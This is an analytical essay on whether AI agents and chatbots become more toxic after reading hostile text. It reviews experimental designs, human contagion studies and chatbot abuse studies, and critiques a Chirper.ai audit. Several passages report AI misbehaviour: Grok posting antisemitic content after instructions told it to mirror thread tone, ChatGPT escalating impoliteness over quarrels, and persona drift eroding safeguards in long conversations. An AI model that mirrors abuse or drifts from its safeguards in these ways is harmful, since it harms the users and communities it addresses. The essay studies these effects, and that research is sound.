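*A*(*x*) = P(toxic reply to *x* | toxic posts read earlier) − P(toxic reply to *x* | harmless posts read instead)

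The agent starts out the same in both histories and otherwise sees the same posts. By the time it answers *x*, the earlier posts no longer appear in the thread or feed in front of it. The agent has absorbed toxicity if *A* is above zero on average over many neutral posts. Since *A* is a difference between probabilities, a single reply, whether insulting or polite, can't show whether the agent has absorbed toxicity. An agent on a real network has only one of the two histories, so nobody can calculate *A* from its record.

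Suppose an agent comments on 150 posts in a month. The number of toxic comments it writes rises from two in the first 75 to ten in the last 75, while the number of hostile posts it comments on rises from ten to fifty. At least five explanations fit this record. The most obvious is that the hostile posts made the agent abusive.

### Five explanations for one record

The first is chance. If an unchanging agent had made 12 toxic comments at random across the 150 posts, two or fewer would have fallen in the first half about 1.6 percent of the time. That is fairly good evidence against chance if the researcher picked the agent in advance. But if the researcher searched a thousand agents with the same totals for a striking case, about 16 would have two or fewer in the first half by chance.

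Mirroring is fully consistent with the record. Suppose the agent insults the author of every fifth hostile post and no one else. It then writes two toxic comments in response to ten hostile posts, and ten in response to fifty. The agent treats a given post the same way at the end of the month as at the beginning.

Selection means that something else makes the agent toxic and also brings it into contact with toxic posts. For example, its creator may have rewritten its description halfway through the month to make it more provocative, and it then picked more fights and wrote more insults. Quarrelsome accounts may also seek out an agent that has insulted someone, or the network's software may send it more heated threads. An election could make everybody's posts nastier in the same week. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, a 2017 paper on influence in social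 networks, treats shared surroundings of this kind as a separate problem from the tendency of similar people to form ties, but both can be mistaken for influence.

The scaffolding may also have saved some of the hostile threads to memory and put them back into the context each time the agent wrote a comment. Or the operator may have trained the model on the month's conversations, which would have changed its weights.

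Changed weights count as absorption if toxic text that the agent had read caused the change. Chance, mirroring and selection don't count. The memory case is disputable. The model is the same as before, and the thread saved in the memory file is in effect a later prompt, so one could fairly say that the toxicity is in the file. A new agent that has never read a hostile post should behave just as badly if the operator gives it a copy of the file, and the old agent should become civil again once the file is deleted.

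On the other hand, an agent is more than its model, and it insults the stranger with the tomato plants because of last week's quarrel, whichever component stored it. A man who would be pleasant again if he forgot a quarrel still bears a grudge. By the definition above, the memory case counts, since *A* describes the whole agent. But it makes sense to call it absorption by the agent and not by the model, because an operator can delete a memory file in seconds but would have to retrain or replace changed weights.

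Memory can also make an agent curt only towards an account that was abusive before. This is closer to delayed mirroring than to absorbed toxicity, so the test post should come from an account the agent has not encountered.

### The no-learning baseline

Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of writing a toxic comment each time, whatever it has read. By the formula for at least one toxic output, the chance that it has *ever* written one is 18 percent after ten comments, 64 percent after fifty, 87 percent after a hundred, and

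1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent

after 150. The curve climbs steeply and then levels off near 100 percent, though nothing about the agent has changed. A rising curve of "ever toxic" is therefore no evidence of absorption. Coppolillo and colleagues plot such curves for agents on Chirper.ai, for up to 150 posts.

Separate curves for hostile and neutral posts don't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always has a 10 percent chance of answering a hostile post with abuse and a 1 percent chance of answering a neutral one that way. After thirty posts of one kind, the chance that it has been abusive at least once is 96 percent if the posts were hostile and 26 percent if they were neutral. The hostile curve is much higher, but mirroring is enough to explain the difference.

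A better measure is the share of toxic comments among all the agents' first comments, among their second comments, and so on. If every comment has a 2 percent chance of being toxic, this share stays flat. But it can still rise, even if no agent changes, when the less toxic agents leave early. If half of the agents have a 1 percent rate and the others 3 percent, the average starts at 2 percent and reaches 3 percent once all the less toxic agents have stopped commenting. Researchers can avoid this error by following the same agents throughout.

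### Designs that can tell the explanations apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts for three tests. A researcher gives the agent neutral posts after a hostile period, then repeats the test with a cleared context, and again after a long run of friendly posts. "Raised" means the agent is more toxic than it would have been without the hostile posts.

| Explanation | Neutral post after toxic ones | Cleared context | Long benign interval |
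|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised |
| Mirroring | Not raised once the hostile posts have left the context | Not raised | Not raised |
| Selection | High, but would be without the hostile posts too | Still high if the description stays | Still high |
| Hostile text in memory | Raised if the system loads that text | Raised if the system reloads it, gone if the memory is erased too | Fades if newer notes replace the hostile ones |
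| Changed weights | Raised | Raised | Raised until someone retrains or replaces the model |

Selection and changed weights are hard to tell apart with these three tests alone, because an agent with a combative description and an agent whose weights have changed both stay abusive through all of them.

Random exposure separates the effect of reading hostile posts from an agent's tendency to choose them. The researcher makes many copies of one agent and randomly assigns each a feed with hostile posts or a harmless one. The copies have the same model and description, so neither can explain a difference between the groups. The researcher also has to count every post an agent was shown, because counting only the posts it chose to answer would mix the two effects again.

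In a more precise version, the researcher pairs the copies and gives both the same posts except for one. Post 40 might be an insult in one run and a mild disagreement on the same subject in the other. Wang and colleagues use a similar design, in which paired runs differ only in one participant's instructions. If other agents can read the insult too, they may turn hostile and send more abuse to the agent being tested. That matters to anyone running a network, but a researcher who wants to measure the insult's effect on a single agent has to fix the rest of the feed in advance.

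Both designs need neutral test posts, which each copy answers in a new context before and after the exposure. People should check that the posts are neutral, because classifiers miss calmly worded hostility. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 percent at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 1,100 independent replies from each group, far more than the invented agent's 150 comments. The researcher can save an agent's state and start every test from that saved copy, so the test itself doesn't alter the agent. But a thousand replies from one saved copy reflect only one history of exposure, so the study also needs many separately exposed copies.

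The experiment ends with a recovery period, in which both groups read the same friendly posts and then answer the test posts again. If the difference between the groups disappears, newer notes may have replaced the hostile ones in memory. If it remains, the researcher can erase the memory and repeat the test. If erasing the memory removes the difference, the effect was in the memory. For example, the share of neutral posts that receive an insulting reply might fall from 6 percent to 2 percent for the copies that read hostile posts, and stay at 2 percent for the control copies. If the difference remains after the deletion, the researcher should compare the weights and, if they are identical, look for stored text that the deletion missed.

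### The same problem in research on people

People who know each other tend to behave alike, and researchers have long argued about whether they influence one another or were similar to begin with. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. Or they may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the unrecorded taste for thrills behind it may lead both to jump. Or both may jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940.

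Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't generally separate influence from unrecorded similarity. Suppose thrill-seekers tend to befriend each other, and Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's behaviour yesterday is evidence of his taste for thrills, and therefore of Ian's, so it helps predict what Ian does today even if Ian never pays Joey any attention. Adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove the link, and neither does assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear. To measure influence without very strong assumptions, a researcher has to observe either the traits that drive the behaviour or those that drive the friendships.

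Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, measured how large this error was in practice, using an experiment in which Facebook had randomly withheld some stories about friends sharing a link. They estimated how much seeing such a story made users share the link themselves, first from the experiment and then from ordinary data. A simple comparison in the ordinary data overstated the effect by 320 percent. Adjusting for demographics hardly helped, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 percent of the error. A study of agents without random exposure should therefore at least measure how toxic each agent was beforehand. Eckles and Bakshy warn that rare behaviours are harder to adjust for, so this may work less well for toxicity than for sharing links.

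Experiments have shown fairly clearly that toxic surroundings make people more toxic while they are in them. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, had 667 people take a quiz and then discuss a news article about the 2016 US presidential primaries. They assigned participants in rotation to an easy quiz or a very hard one, meant to put them in a bad mood, and to a discussion that opened with three ordinary comments or three trolling ones. Trolling here included swearing, personal attacks and irrelevant provocation. Two experts who didn't know the conditions labelled the replies. After an easy quiz and ordinary comments, 35 percent of the posts were trolling. The trolling comments alone raised this to 47 percent, and together with the hard quiz to 68 percent. (The paper's text gives 49 percent for the trolling comments alone, but its table and regression support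 47.)

All of this happened within one discussion, so it could be mirroring. To look for longer effects, Cheng and colleagues analyzed 16.5 million comments on CNN.com, where readers could flag abusive posts. They compared pairs of users from the same discussion who had no flagged posts of their own. One user in each pair had joined a thread where someone else's post was flagged, and the other had joined a thread without flagged posts. In their next discussion, 2.2 percent of the first group's posts were flagged, compared with 1.7 percent of the second group's.

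Of the results on people discussed here, this one comes closest to showing absorbed toxicity, because the later discussion was separate from the first. But the effect is small, and the users chose their own threads. Cheng and colleagues argue that the users' clean records make it unlikely that they were simply trolls. However, a clean record is weak evidence if a user had posted only once or twice before, as some may have. Quarrelsome people may also prefer heated threads even if nobody has flagged them yet.

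They also found that users who had just written a flagged post were most likely to write another if they posted again within five minutes, and less likely the longer they waited. They suggest that a bad mood wears off, though they admit that people with more self-control may wait longer before posting again.

Online games come closer to random exposure, because the software often chooses who plays with whom. Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024), in *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, studied voice chat in *Call of Duty: Warzone*. They predicted each teammate's behaviour from how often that teammate used toxic speech in matches with other players, which kept the player's own provocations out of the estimate. In pairs formed by the software, a toxic teammate raised a player's chance of toxic speech by 2.9 percentage points, compared with an average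 of 0.1 percent. The estimate assumes that teammates with a record of toxic speech affect others only through what they say, although they may also be more annoying to play with. It also covers only the current match, as does a follow-up on another *Call of Duty* game, *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (2025).

The strongest evidence from everyday life is a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For about half of them, chosen at random, the extension spent six weeks hiding everything on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with a toxicity score above 0.3, in most cases as measured by the classifier Detoxify. This lowered the average toxicity of what these users saw by 73 percent. Their own posts and comments became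 about 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less on Twitter, with no clear change on YouTube.

Random assignment rules out selection as the explanation. Mirroring is still possible, because people who see fewer insults have fewer to answer, and the researchers measured users' posts only while the extension was hiding content. They also asked users at the end to rate how toxic seven statements were, to check whether exposure had made abuse seem more normal. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly, though only about half of the users answered the survey.

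Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent, but these users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Users' own preferences therefore probably matter a good deal, since that proportion wouldn't have risen if people passed on a fixed share of what they saw.

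A newer field experiment has two features that studies of agents could copy. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some users and an equal share of randomly chosen posts from others, so seeing fewer posts couldn't by itself explain the result. They also surveyed the users again six weeks after the intervention ended. They measured mental health, which surprisingly got worse when toxic posts were hidden and was still worse at the follow-up. A similar follow-up of what people write would test absorption directly.

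### Which parts carry over to models

The argument about selection applies fully to anyone watching a network from outside. An agent's description can shape both the threads it enters and the way it writes, just as a taste for thrills shapes both Ian's friendships and his jumps. But an operator is in a much better position than a psychologist, because the agent's description, model and memory are all files. The operator therefore has access to the traits that Shalizi and Thomas treat as hidden, and can also run the same agent twice.

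The human evidence on mood applies poorly to agents, because an unchanged model keeps no mood between calls. A person who leaves an argument angry stays angry for a while without rereading it. Waiting ten minutes may calm a commenter on CNN.com, but a hostile note in an agent's memory has the same effect after a year if the scaffolding still loads it. A benign interval helps only if it changes what the system stores or loads, so researchers should measure it in posts read and notes replaced as well as in days.

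Researchers who study people also assume that changing one person leaves the others unchanged. With agents, this assumption fails if the operator trains a shared model on the network's conversations. An agent that never read a hostile post then changes along with one that read hundreds, so comparing the two shows no effect even if both have become more abusive. To detect such a change, researchers need a copy of the model from before that training as the control.

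## Does a hostile conversation make the model hostile?

If hostile text affects a model at all, the effect should be easiest to see within a single conversation, where the abuse stays in the context. The model may mirror the user by answering an insult with an insult. It would go beyond mirroring if it were still rude ten messages later, when the user had calmed down and asked an unrelated question. Even that wouldn't be absorbed toxicity in the strict sense, because the old insults would still be in the context. Most studies of hostile conversations don't test for this lingering rudeness.

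### Toxic users and toxic answers

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbot services between April 2023 and October 2025. They scored the messages with Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation classifier, counting any Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic. The table shows the percentage of messages that each tool labelled toxic.

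| Platform | Conversations | Users (Detoxify) | Users (OpenAI) | Model (Detoxify) | Model (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 14,415 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 946 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The two tools give different results for which model is worst. The toxic answers behind Claude's 6.4 percent also come from very few conversations. Detoxify found a toxic answer in only 4.8 percent of the Claude conversations, so roughly 240 toxic answers came from about 45 conversations. People also choose which conversations to share. In WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI used to test GPT-4.5, OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05 percent of user messages, about twice the overall rate here.

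To test for mirroring, Yan and colleagues separately averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and the model's answers in each conversation, then correlated the two averages. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.45 on Perplexity to 0.66 on ChatGPT with Detoxify, and from 0.45 to 0.63 with OpenAI's classifier. They conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic answers on every platform.

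The correlation is solid, but "elicit" overstates it, because averaging discards the order of the messages. Suppose a user writes one insult that scores 0.8 and three harmless messages that score 0. If the model insults the user back once, scoring 0.6, and is then polite, its average is 0.15. The average is the same if the model ignores the insult but is slightly rude in each of the next three answers, scoring 0.2 every time, or if the model was rude first and the user's insult came afterwards. So the averages can't show who started it or whether the effect lasted. Many conversations were too short for it to last, since at least half of those on Perplexity, Grok and Gemini consist of a single exchange.

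Requests for toxic text also raise the correlation. When a user asks for an obscene joke or the translation of a threat, both the request and a compliant answer can score high, even though nobody has been insulted. Harmless conversations may contribute too. A chat about a war might score 0.004 on both sides and one about gardening 0.001, and Spearman's correlation counts that difference in rank as much as any other. When Yan and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the scores into account, the Detoxify figure for ChatGPT fell from 0.66 to 0.30.

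The collection preserves the order of the messages, so a better test is possible. A researcher could compare the answers to harmless messages that users wrote after an outburst with the answers to similar messages in conversations that were civil throughout.

### What users bring with them

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied only the users' side. They analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, held from April to August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models. They detected hostility in two ways, using a list of phrases typical of insults, threats and jailbreaks aimed at the assistant, and the harassment and hate labels that OpenAI's moderation classifier had given each message.

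OpenAI's classifier and the phrase list barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues had a language model check 223 messages that the classifier had labelled as harassment or hate and the phrase list had missed. Only 8.1 percent were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others were requests for toxic text, such as racist jokes. This is good evidence that such requests inflate the correlations in ShareChat, which uses OpenAI's classifier as one of its two tools. About 60 percent of the phrase list's matches were false alarms. After correcting for both kinds of error, Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.9 percent of user messages mistreated the assistant, on a site that attracts people who like to provoke models.

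By OpenAI's labels, 0.54 percent of conversations with claude-1 contained a hostile user message, compared with 7.21 percent for fastchat-t5-3b. The biggest differences between models were in users' first messages, which the models can't have provoked because they hadn't yet replied. The share of first messages that were hostile ranged from 0.20 to 7.03 percent across models, a factor of about 36. Among user messages that followed an answer, it ranged from 0.34 to 2.26 percent, a factor of about 7.

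This is selection, since users write their first message before the model has done anything in that conversation. The factor of 36 is uncertain because the lowest rate is based on six messages, and many openings were copies of the same text. Without the copies, the factor falls to about 15, still well above 7. Users may have chosen a model for its reputation or tailored their opening to it, and the data don't distinguish between these possibilities.

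The word "hostile" is also slightly misleading here. By the audit's counts, only about 13 percent of the messages that OpenAI's classifier labelled as harassment or hate were aimed at the assistant. So the models differed mainly in how many of their users wanted offensive text. A model with many such users would probably write more toxic answers too, so the rates of flagged messages and toxic answers would rise together even if insults had no effect on the model.

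The model can also influence the user. Right after the assistant apologised, 3.16 percent of user messages matched the phrase list, compared with 1.66 percent otherwise. This may be because the assistant often apologises instead of giving a working answer, though conversations that are going badly will contain more apologies and more anger anyway. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults and threats rose from 0.53 percent of second messages to 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. Zeng and colleagues didn't score the models' answers for toxicity, so we can't tell from their audit whether the models became ruder as the users did.

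### What models do under abuse

Researchers can rule out selection by writing the users' messages themselves. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models in July 2026 for *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. Each conversation had five user messages. The first was a harmless request about programming, facts, planning or writing. The next four moved from frustration to an insult, personal abuse and then sustained abuse, while the task stayed the same. Each model went through 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. Three other language models labelled the replies.

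The table shows the percentage of replies to the fifth message that had each property. A model "left" if it said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. It "stepped back" if it paused or withdrew in some other way. A model could step back and still do some work on the task in the same reply.

| Model | Left | Stepped back | Worked on the task | Objected to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
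| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 88 | 15 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6 | 79 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 29 | 92 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| Qwen3 Max | 27 | 35 | 33 | 38 |

Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 mostly kept working and objected to the tone. The two Claude models always said they were still available but seldom did any work in that reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro left the conversation half the time, typically with a short closing line and no complaint. Human checkers agreed with the labels fairly well on leaving and less well on stepping back, so the second column is less certain.

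None of the eight models left the conversation in the first three replies. Across all eight, models left in 4 of 384 replies to the fourth message and 62 of 384 replies to the fifth. The effect of the abuse could have built up over the conversation. But the fifth message was also the harshest, and a model that saw only that message might have left just as often.

Guey and colleagues did not score the replies for toxicity. None of the columns shows whether the models became hostile, because a model can object to an insult politely or continue the task with contempt. This would be easy to check, since all 2,240 replies are public and anyone can run a classifier on them. The abuse also continued to the end of each conversation, so the study did not test whether any effect lingered after it stopped. Testing that would take new conversations with a sixth, neutral message.

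In a field experiment described in *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues looked at how chatbots spoke to hostile people. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited Reddit users whose toxic comments had been removed to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had the user's removed comment in their context from the start. The researchers read 150 of the 553 conversations closely, and users trolled or were hostile in about a fifth of those. Some people cursed at the chatbot or tried to jailbreak it, but it never answered with anger or frustration.

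This is encouraging, since both models are old. But the chatbots had instructions to help people reflect on their behaviour, and half the conversations had at most three messages from each side. Foote and colleagues judged the tone by reading the conversations and didn't report toxicity scores for the chatbots. Several users found the chatbots condescending, a kind of rudeness that classifiers also tend to miss.

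### Writing lines for a quarrel

An experiment with ChatGPT 4.0 seems to suggest the opposite. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) used five real quarrels over parking spaces from YouTube videos. At each turn of a quarrel, they gave ChatGPT everything the people had said so far and asked for the most plausible response by the next speaker.

They gave each line an impoliteness score:

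2 × (insulting phrases) + (rude words) + (1 if it addresses "you") + (length, rescaled)

"Idiot!" scores 3 points before the adjustment for length, because it is both a rude word and a standard form of insult. ChatGPT's lines scored about half a point lower than the human-written ones. They contained fewer swear words but more sarcasm and other indirect insults, which appeared in 27 percent of its lines and 9 percent of the human ones. But its lines became ruder as the quarrels went on, by about one point every fifteen turns. In one quarrel, it had a bystander threaten to scratch the driver's car.

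Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a long hostile exchange can gradually override a model's safeguards. Desmarais (2026) reported the result for Euronews in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*. "Mirrors" is a fair word, but it is less clear whether the experiment measured ChatGPT's own hostility or that of the person it was speaking for. The researchers say they did not ask ChatGPT to reproduce the human conversations, but the prompt named a speaker and asked what that person would plausibly say. That task is more like writing dialogue for an angry character than being insulted by a user. In a heated argument, the plausible answer is an insult, and because quarrels between people tend to get ruder as they go on, an accurate prediction would get ruder too.

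ChatGPT's predictions weren't always accurate, though. In one quarrel, a woman said "Excuse me" and politely asked a man to move, but ChatGPT predicted that she would tell him to get a grip. This fits the experiment with past tweets, in which models exaggerated hostility when they imitated people. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* doesn't test how ChatGPT would answer a harmless question after the quarrel.

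In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) used the best design for testing this. They gave five models the same 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish with no earlier messages, after polite messages and after rude ones. Because the prompt stays the same, a difference between the answers should come from the earlier messages. Toxicity, which they scored with a classifier from Unitary, was one of eight things they measured.

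The least toxic answers, with an average toxicity of 0.013, came from Llama 3 when it responded to blunt commands after rude messages. Mehta and colleagues suggest that earlier rudeness may strengthen a model's safeguards. That is possible, but this was the best of 75 combinations of model, history and prompt style, so it could be due to chance. Their main results use a single quality score, from 0 to 1, that averages all eight measures. In English, answers scored 0.03 higher on average after polite messages than after rude ones, while rude messages and no messages gave similar results. So rudeness did little harm to the answers overall. The rude messages were also mild, because the researchers had excluded slurs and hate speech.

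### Grok in July 2025

The best-known chatbot to turn hateful in public threads is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update from the previous evening that had restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

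xAI said that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, including ablations, in which one removes parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces its explanation. One line told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response". Another told it to reply "just like a human", and a third not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put the tone of earlier posts above its own values, and so to reinforce hate speech that was already in the thread. It should have answered responsibly or refused.

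Grok was mirroring the threads because its instructions told it to. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, the same model would have behaved normally in the same threads without those lines. xAI doesn't report that the hatred persisted in unrelated threads, as it would have if Grok had absorbed it. xAI also doesn't suggest that users had changed the model itself, as people often say happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

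Engadget reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting, which fits this explanation less well. The line about offending people may explain those references, since it applied in every thread, whatever the tone. Grok can also look up recent posts on X, so it could have read its own remarks later that day, as a crude form of memory, but there is no evidence that this happened.

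The explanation also comes from xAI, which had good reason to blame the instructions rather than the model. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that while xAI was still removing the posts, it announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Because this changed as well as the instructions, Grok's better behaviour afterwards is weak evidence about the cause. The ablations are stronger evidence, if xAI described them accurately.

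### Drift in long conversations

Grok's instructions worked too well, but in a long conversation the instructions that keep a model friendly may lose their effect. Researchers call this persona drift, a gradual departure from the character set by the developer or the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suspect that the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the context grows. The experiment had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), so newer models may drift more slowly.

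A model could well become more hostile if a friendly instruction loses its effect as insults accumulate, but recent work on drift mostly measures other things. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a model's internal state along a direction that separates the helpful assistant from other characters. Another model simulated the user in 100 conversations per topic, each with up to 15 turns. The three models tested stayed close to the assistant when the topic was programming or writing, and moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

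*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in very long programming sessions, one of which had 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes mainly affected how the models described themselves and the style in which they wrote. *SPASM* (2026) repeatedly asks a simulated character about its worries, feelings and goals. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and defines drift after *t* turns as

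drift = 1 − cos(answer at turn *t*, first answer)

where cos is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction.

These measures track how far a model drifts, not how toxic it becomes. A model that becomes wistful can show large drift on all of them, while one that becomes slightly ruder may show almost none. Drift could even make a model less toxic. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites another 2024 study in which models gradually stopped following the constraints users had set and returned to their default behaviour, which for an aligned model playing a bully is politeness. However, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* mentions an experiment in which agents instructed to debate had less stable personas, so drift may matter most in arguments.

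Researchers could test this by using neutral test posts, as in the last section, in two long conversations, one hostile and one friendly. They could then have the model summarise each conversation and continue from the summary, as programming agents do. In *ContextEcho*, summarising did not reliably undo the drift. If the same is true of hostility, the model could stay hostile even after a summary has replaced the insults.

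## Do agents on Chirper.ai become toxic after meeting toxic posts?

When a user insults a chatbot, the conversation usually continues, so the insults stay in the context. An agent on a social network may comment on a hostile post, then on a post about tomato plants, then on another hostile post. A long record of such comments could show whether hostility carries over from one to the next. Coppolillo and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind in the records of Chirper.ai. They call exposure to harmful content a "critical risk factor" for agents in their audit, which appeared on January 3, 2026, and was revised on January 20.

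The audit gives decent evidence that toxic posts tend to attract toxic comments. It doesn't show that reading toxic posts makes an agent more toxic afterwards, because agents that never change could produce nearly all of its results.

### The platform and its records

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023 and looks much like X. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) describes how its agents find something to comment on. The software repeatedly prompts the model to choose from a list of actions, such as writing a post, searching for posts by keyword, listing trending posts, replying to a post or following another agent. Each prompt includes the agent's backstory, so a combative character can affect both which threads an agent enters and what it writes in them.

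The agents also have a memory in which the platform keeps a short text summary of whether earlier encounters with another agent were broadly positive or negative, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026). A quarrel could therefore affect an agent's later comments, at least those to the same opponent.

Coppolillo and colleagues obtained 10.42 million posts and comments, with permission to use the data. About 75,000 agents, created by more than 30,000 people, wrote these texts. The researchers scored the texts with Detoxify and kept only the English ones, about 8 million, to avoid unreliable scores in other languages.

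Ten models wrote the texts. Nous-Capybara, an open model with 34 billion weights, wrote 48 percent of them and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 34.7 percent. Another open model, Airoboros, wrote 7.8 percent, and the remaining seven wrote less than 5 percent each. These models are now old, so even a firm result about them might not hold for today's agents. (Fadaei and colleagues say that the platform mainly used Claude 3.7 in the year to April 2024, which can't be right, since Anthropic released that model in 2025.)

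### Why exposure means commenting

Chirper.ai doesn't document how it selects the posts an agent sees, so Coppolillo and colleagues had to infer what each agent had read. They tried two guesses, that agents see everything posted by the accounts they follow, and that agents who comment on the same posts also see the same posts. The exposure predicted by each guess had no meaningful correlation with what the agents liked or commented on. They therefore counted an agent as exposed only to the posts it had commented on, and called each of these posts a stimulus and the agent's comment a response.

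They describe this definition as conservative, since an agent has probably read many posts without commenting on them. The definition is conservative about total exposure, but it also ties exposure to writing. A post counts only if the agent commented on it, and that comment may be toxic, so an agent with more counted exposure has also had more chances to be toxic. The count also leaves out hostile posts that an agent read and ignored, which may be the cases in which exposure had no effect.

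The audit counts a text as toxic if its score is in the top tenth of all scores. In *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) scored 7.8 million texts from the same platform with Perspective, and 1.3 percent scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Unless Detoxify's scores are much higher than Perspective's, most of the texts the audit labels toxic would not count as toxic in most other studies.

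### The four correlations

Coppolillo and colleagues first counted the toxic and non-toxic posts each agent had answered, and the toxic and non-toxic comments it had written in response. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the post counts and the comment counts across agents.

| | Toxic posts | Non-toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| Non-toxic comments | 0.957 | 0.977 |

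They conclude that a post's toxicity affects the response but doesn't determine it, and that agents often give non-toxic replies to toxic posts.

These correlations are weak evidence of how much a post's toxicity matters. An agent that has commented a thousand times will usually have higher counts of everything than one that has commented ten times, which is enough to make all four correlations high. The correlations for non-toxic comments also come close to comparing a number with itself. If agents answer nine out of ten toxic posts harmlessly, the number of harmless answers is about nine-tenths of the number of toxic posts, so the two rise together.

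The correlations for toxic comments have a similar problem. Suppose every agent answered exactly 1 percent of harmless posts and 30 percent of toxic posts with a toxic comment. Both correlations would be 1, even though toxic posts would be thirty times as likely to get a toxic comment. Measuring the effect of a post's toxicity requires the rates themselves.

For a broader category of abuse, Zhu and colleagues report that, on average, 16.7 percent of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0 percent under other posts. Mirroring is the natural explanation, but some of the difference may be due to selection, because combative agents may choose abusive posts and creators can direct their agents to comment on particular posts. Comparing each agent's comments on abusive posts with its own comments on other posts would remove much of this selection effect.

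Coppolillo and colleagues say that most toxic responses followed toxic posts, but Zhu and colleagues found that only 16.6 percent of abusive comments were under abusive posts. Different thresholds for toxicity probably explain much of this gap, because when more posts count as toxic, more of the toxic comments will be under toxic posts.

### The rising curves

For the audit's central result, Coppolillo and colleagues calculated the share of agents that had written at least *x* toxic comments after *n* stimulus posts, with *x* set at the 30th percentile of the distribution of toxic responses. The share rises with *n* and reaches practically 100 percent by 150 posts. The researchers compare this rise with studies in which people become more likely to adopt something after seeing it repeatedly.

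An agent that never changes also produces a rising curve, as the no-learning baseline showed, and the audit's threshold would make that curve steep because it counts one text in ten as toxic. If each comment had a 10 percent chance of being toxic, more than 99 percent of agents would post at least five toxic comments within their first 150, so most would be counted even if the cutoff were five. Real agents differ in how toxic they are, and the less toxic ones would take longer.

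Coppolillo and colleagues then plotted toxic and non-toxic posts separately, and the share of toxic agents rose with the number of either kind. Exposure to toxicity can't easily explain the rise with non-toxic posts. The researchers suggest that repeated interaction is itself a "risk amplifier". A simpler explanation is that agents who have commented more often have had more opportunities to write something toxic.

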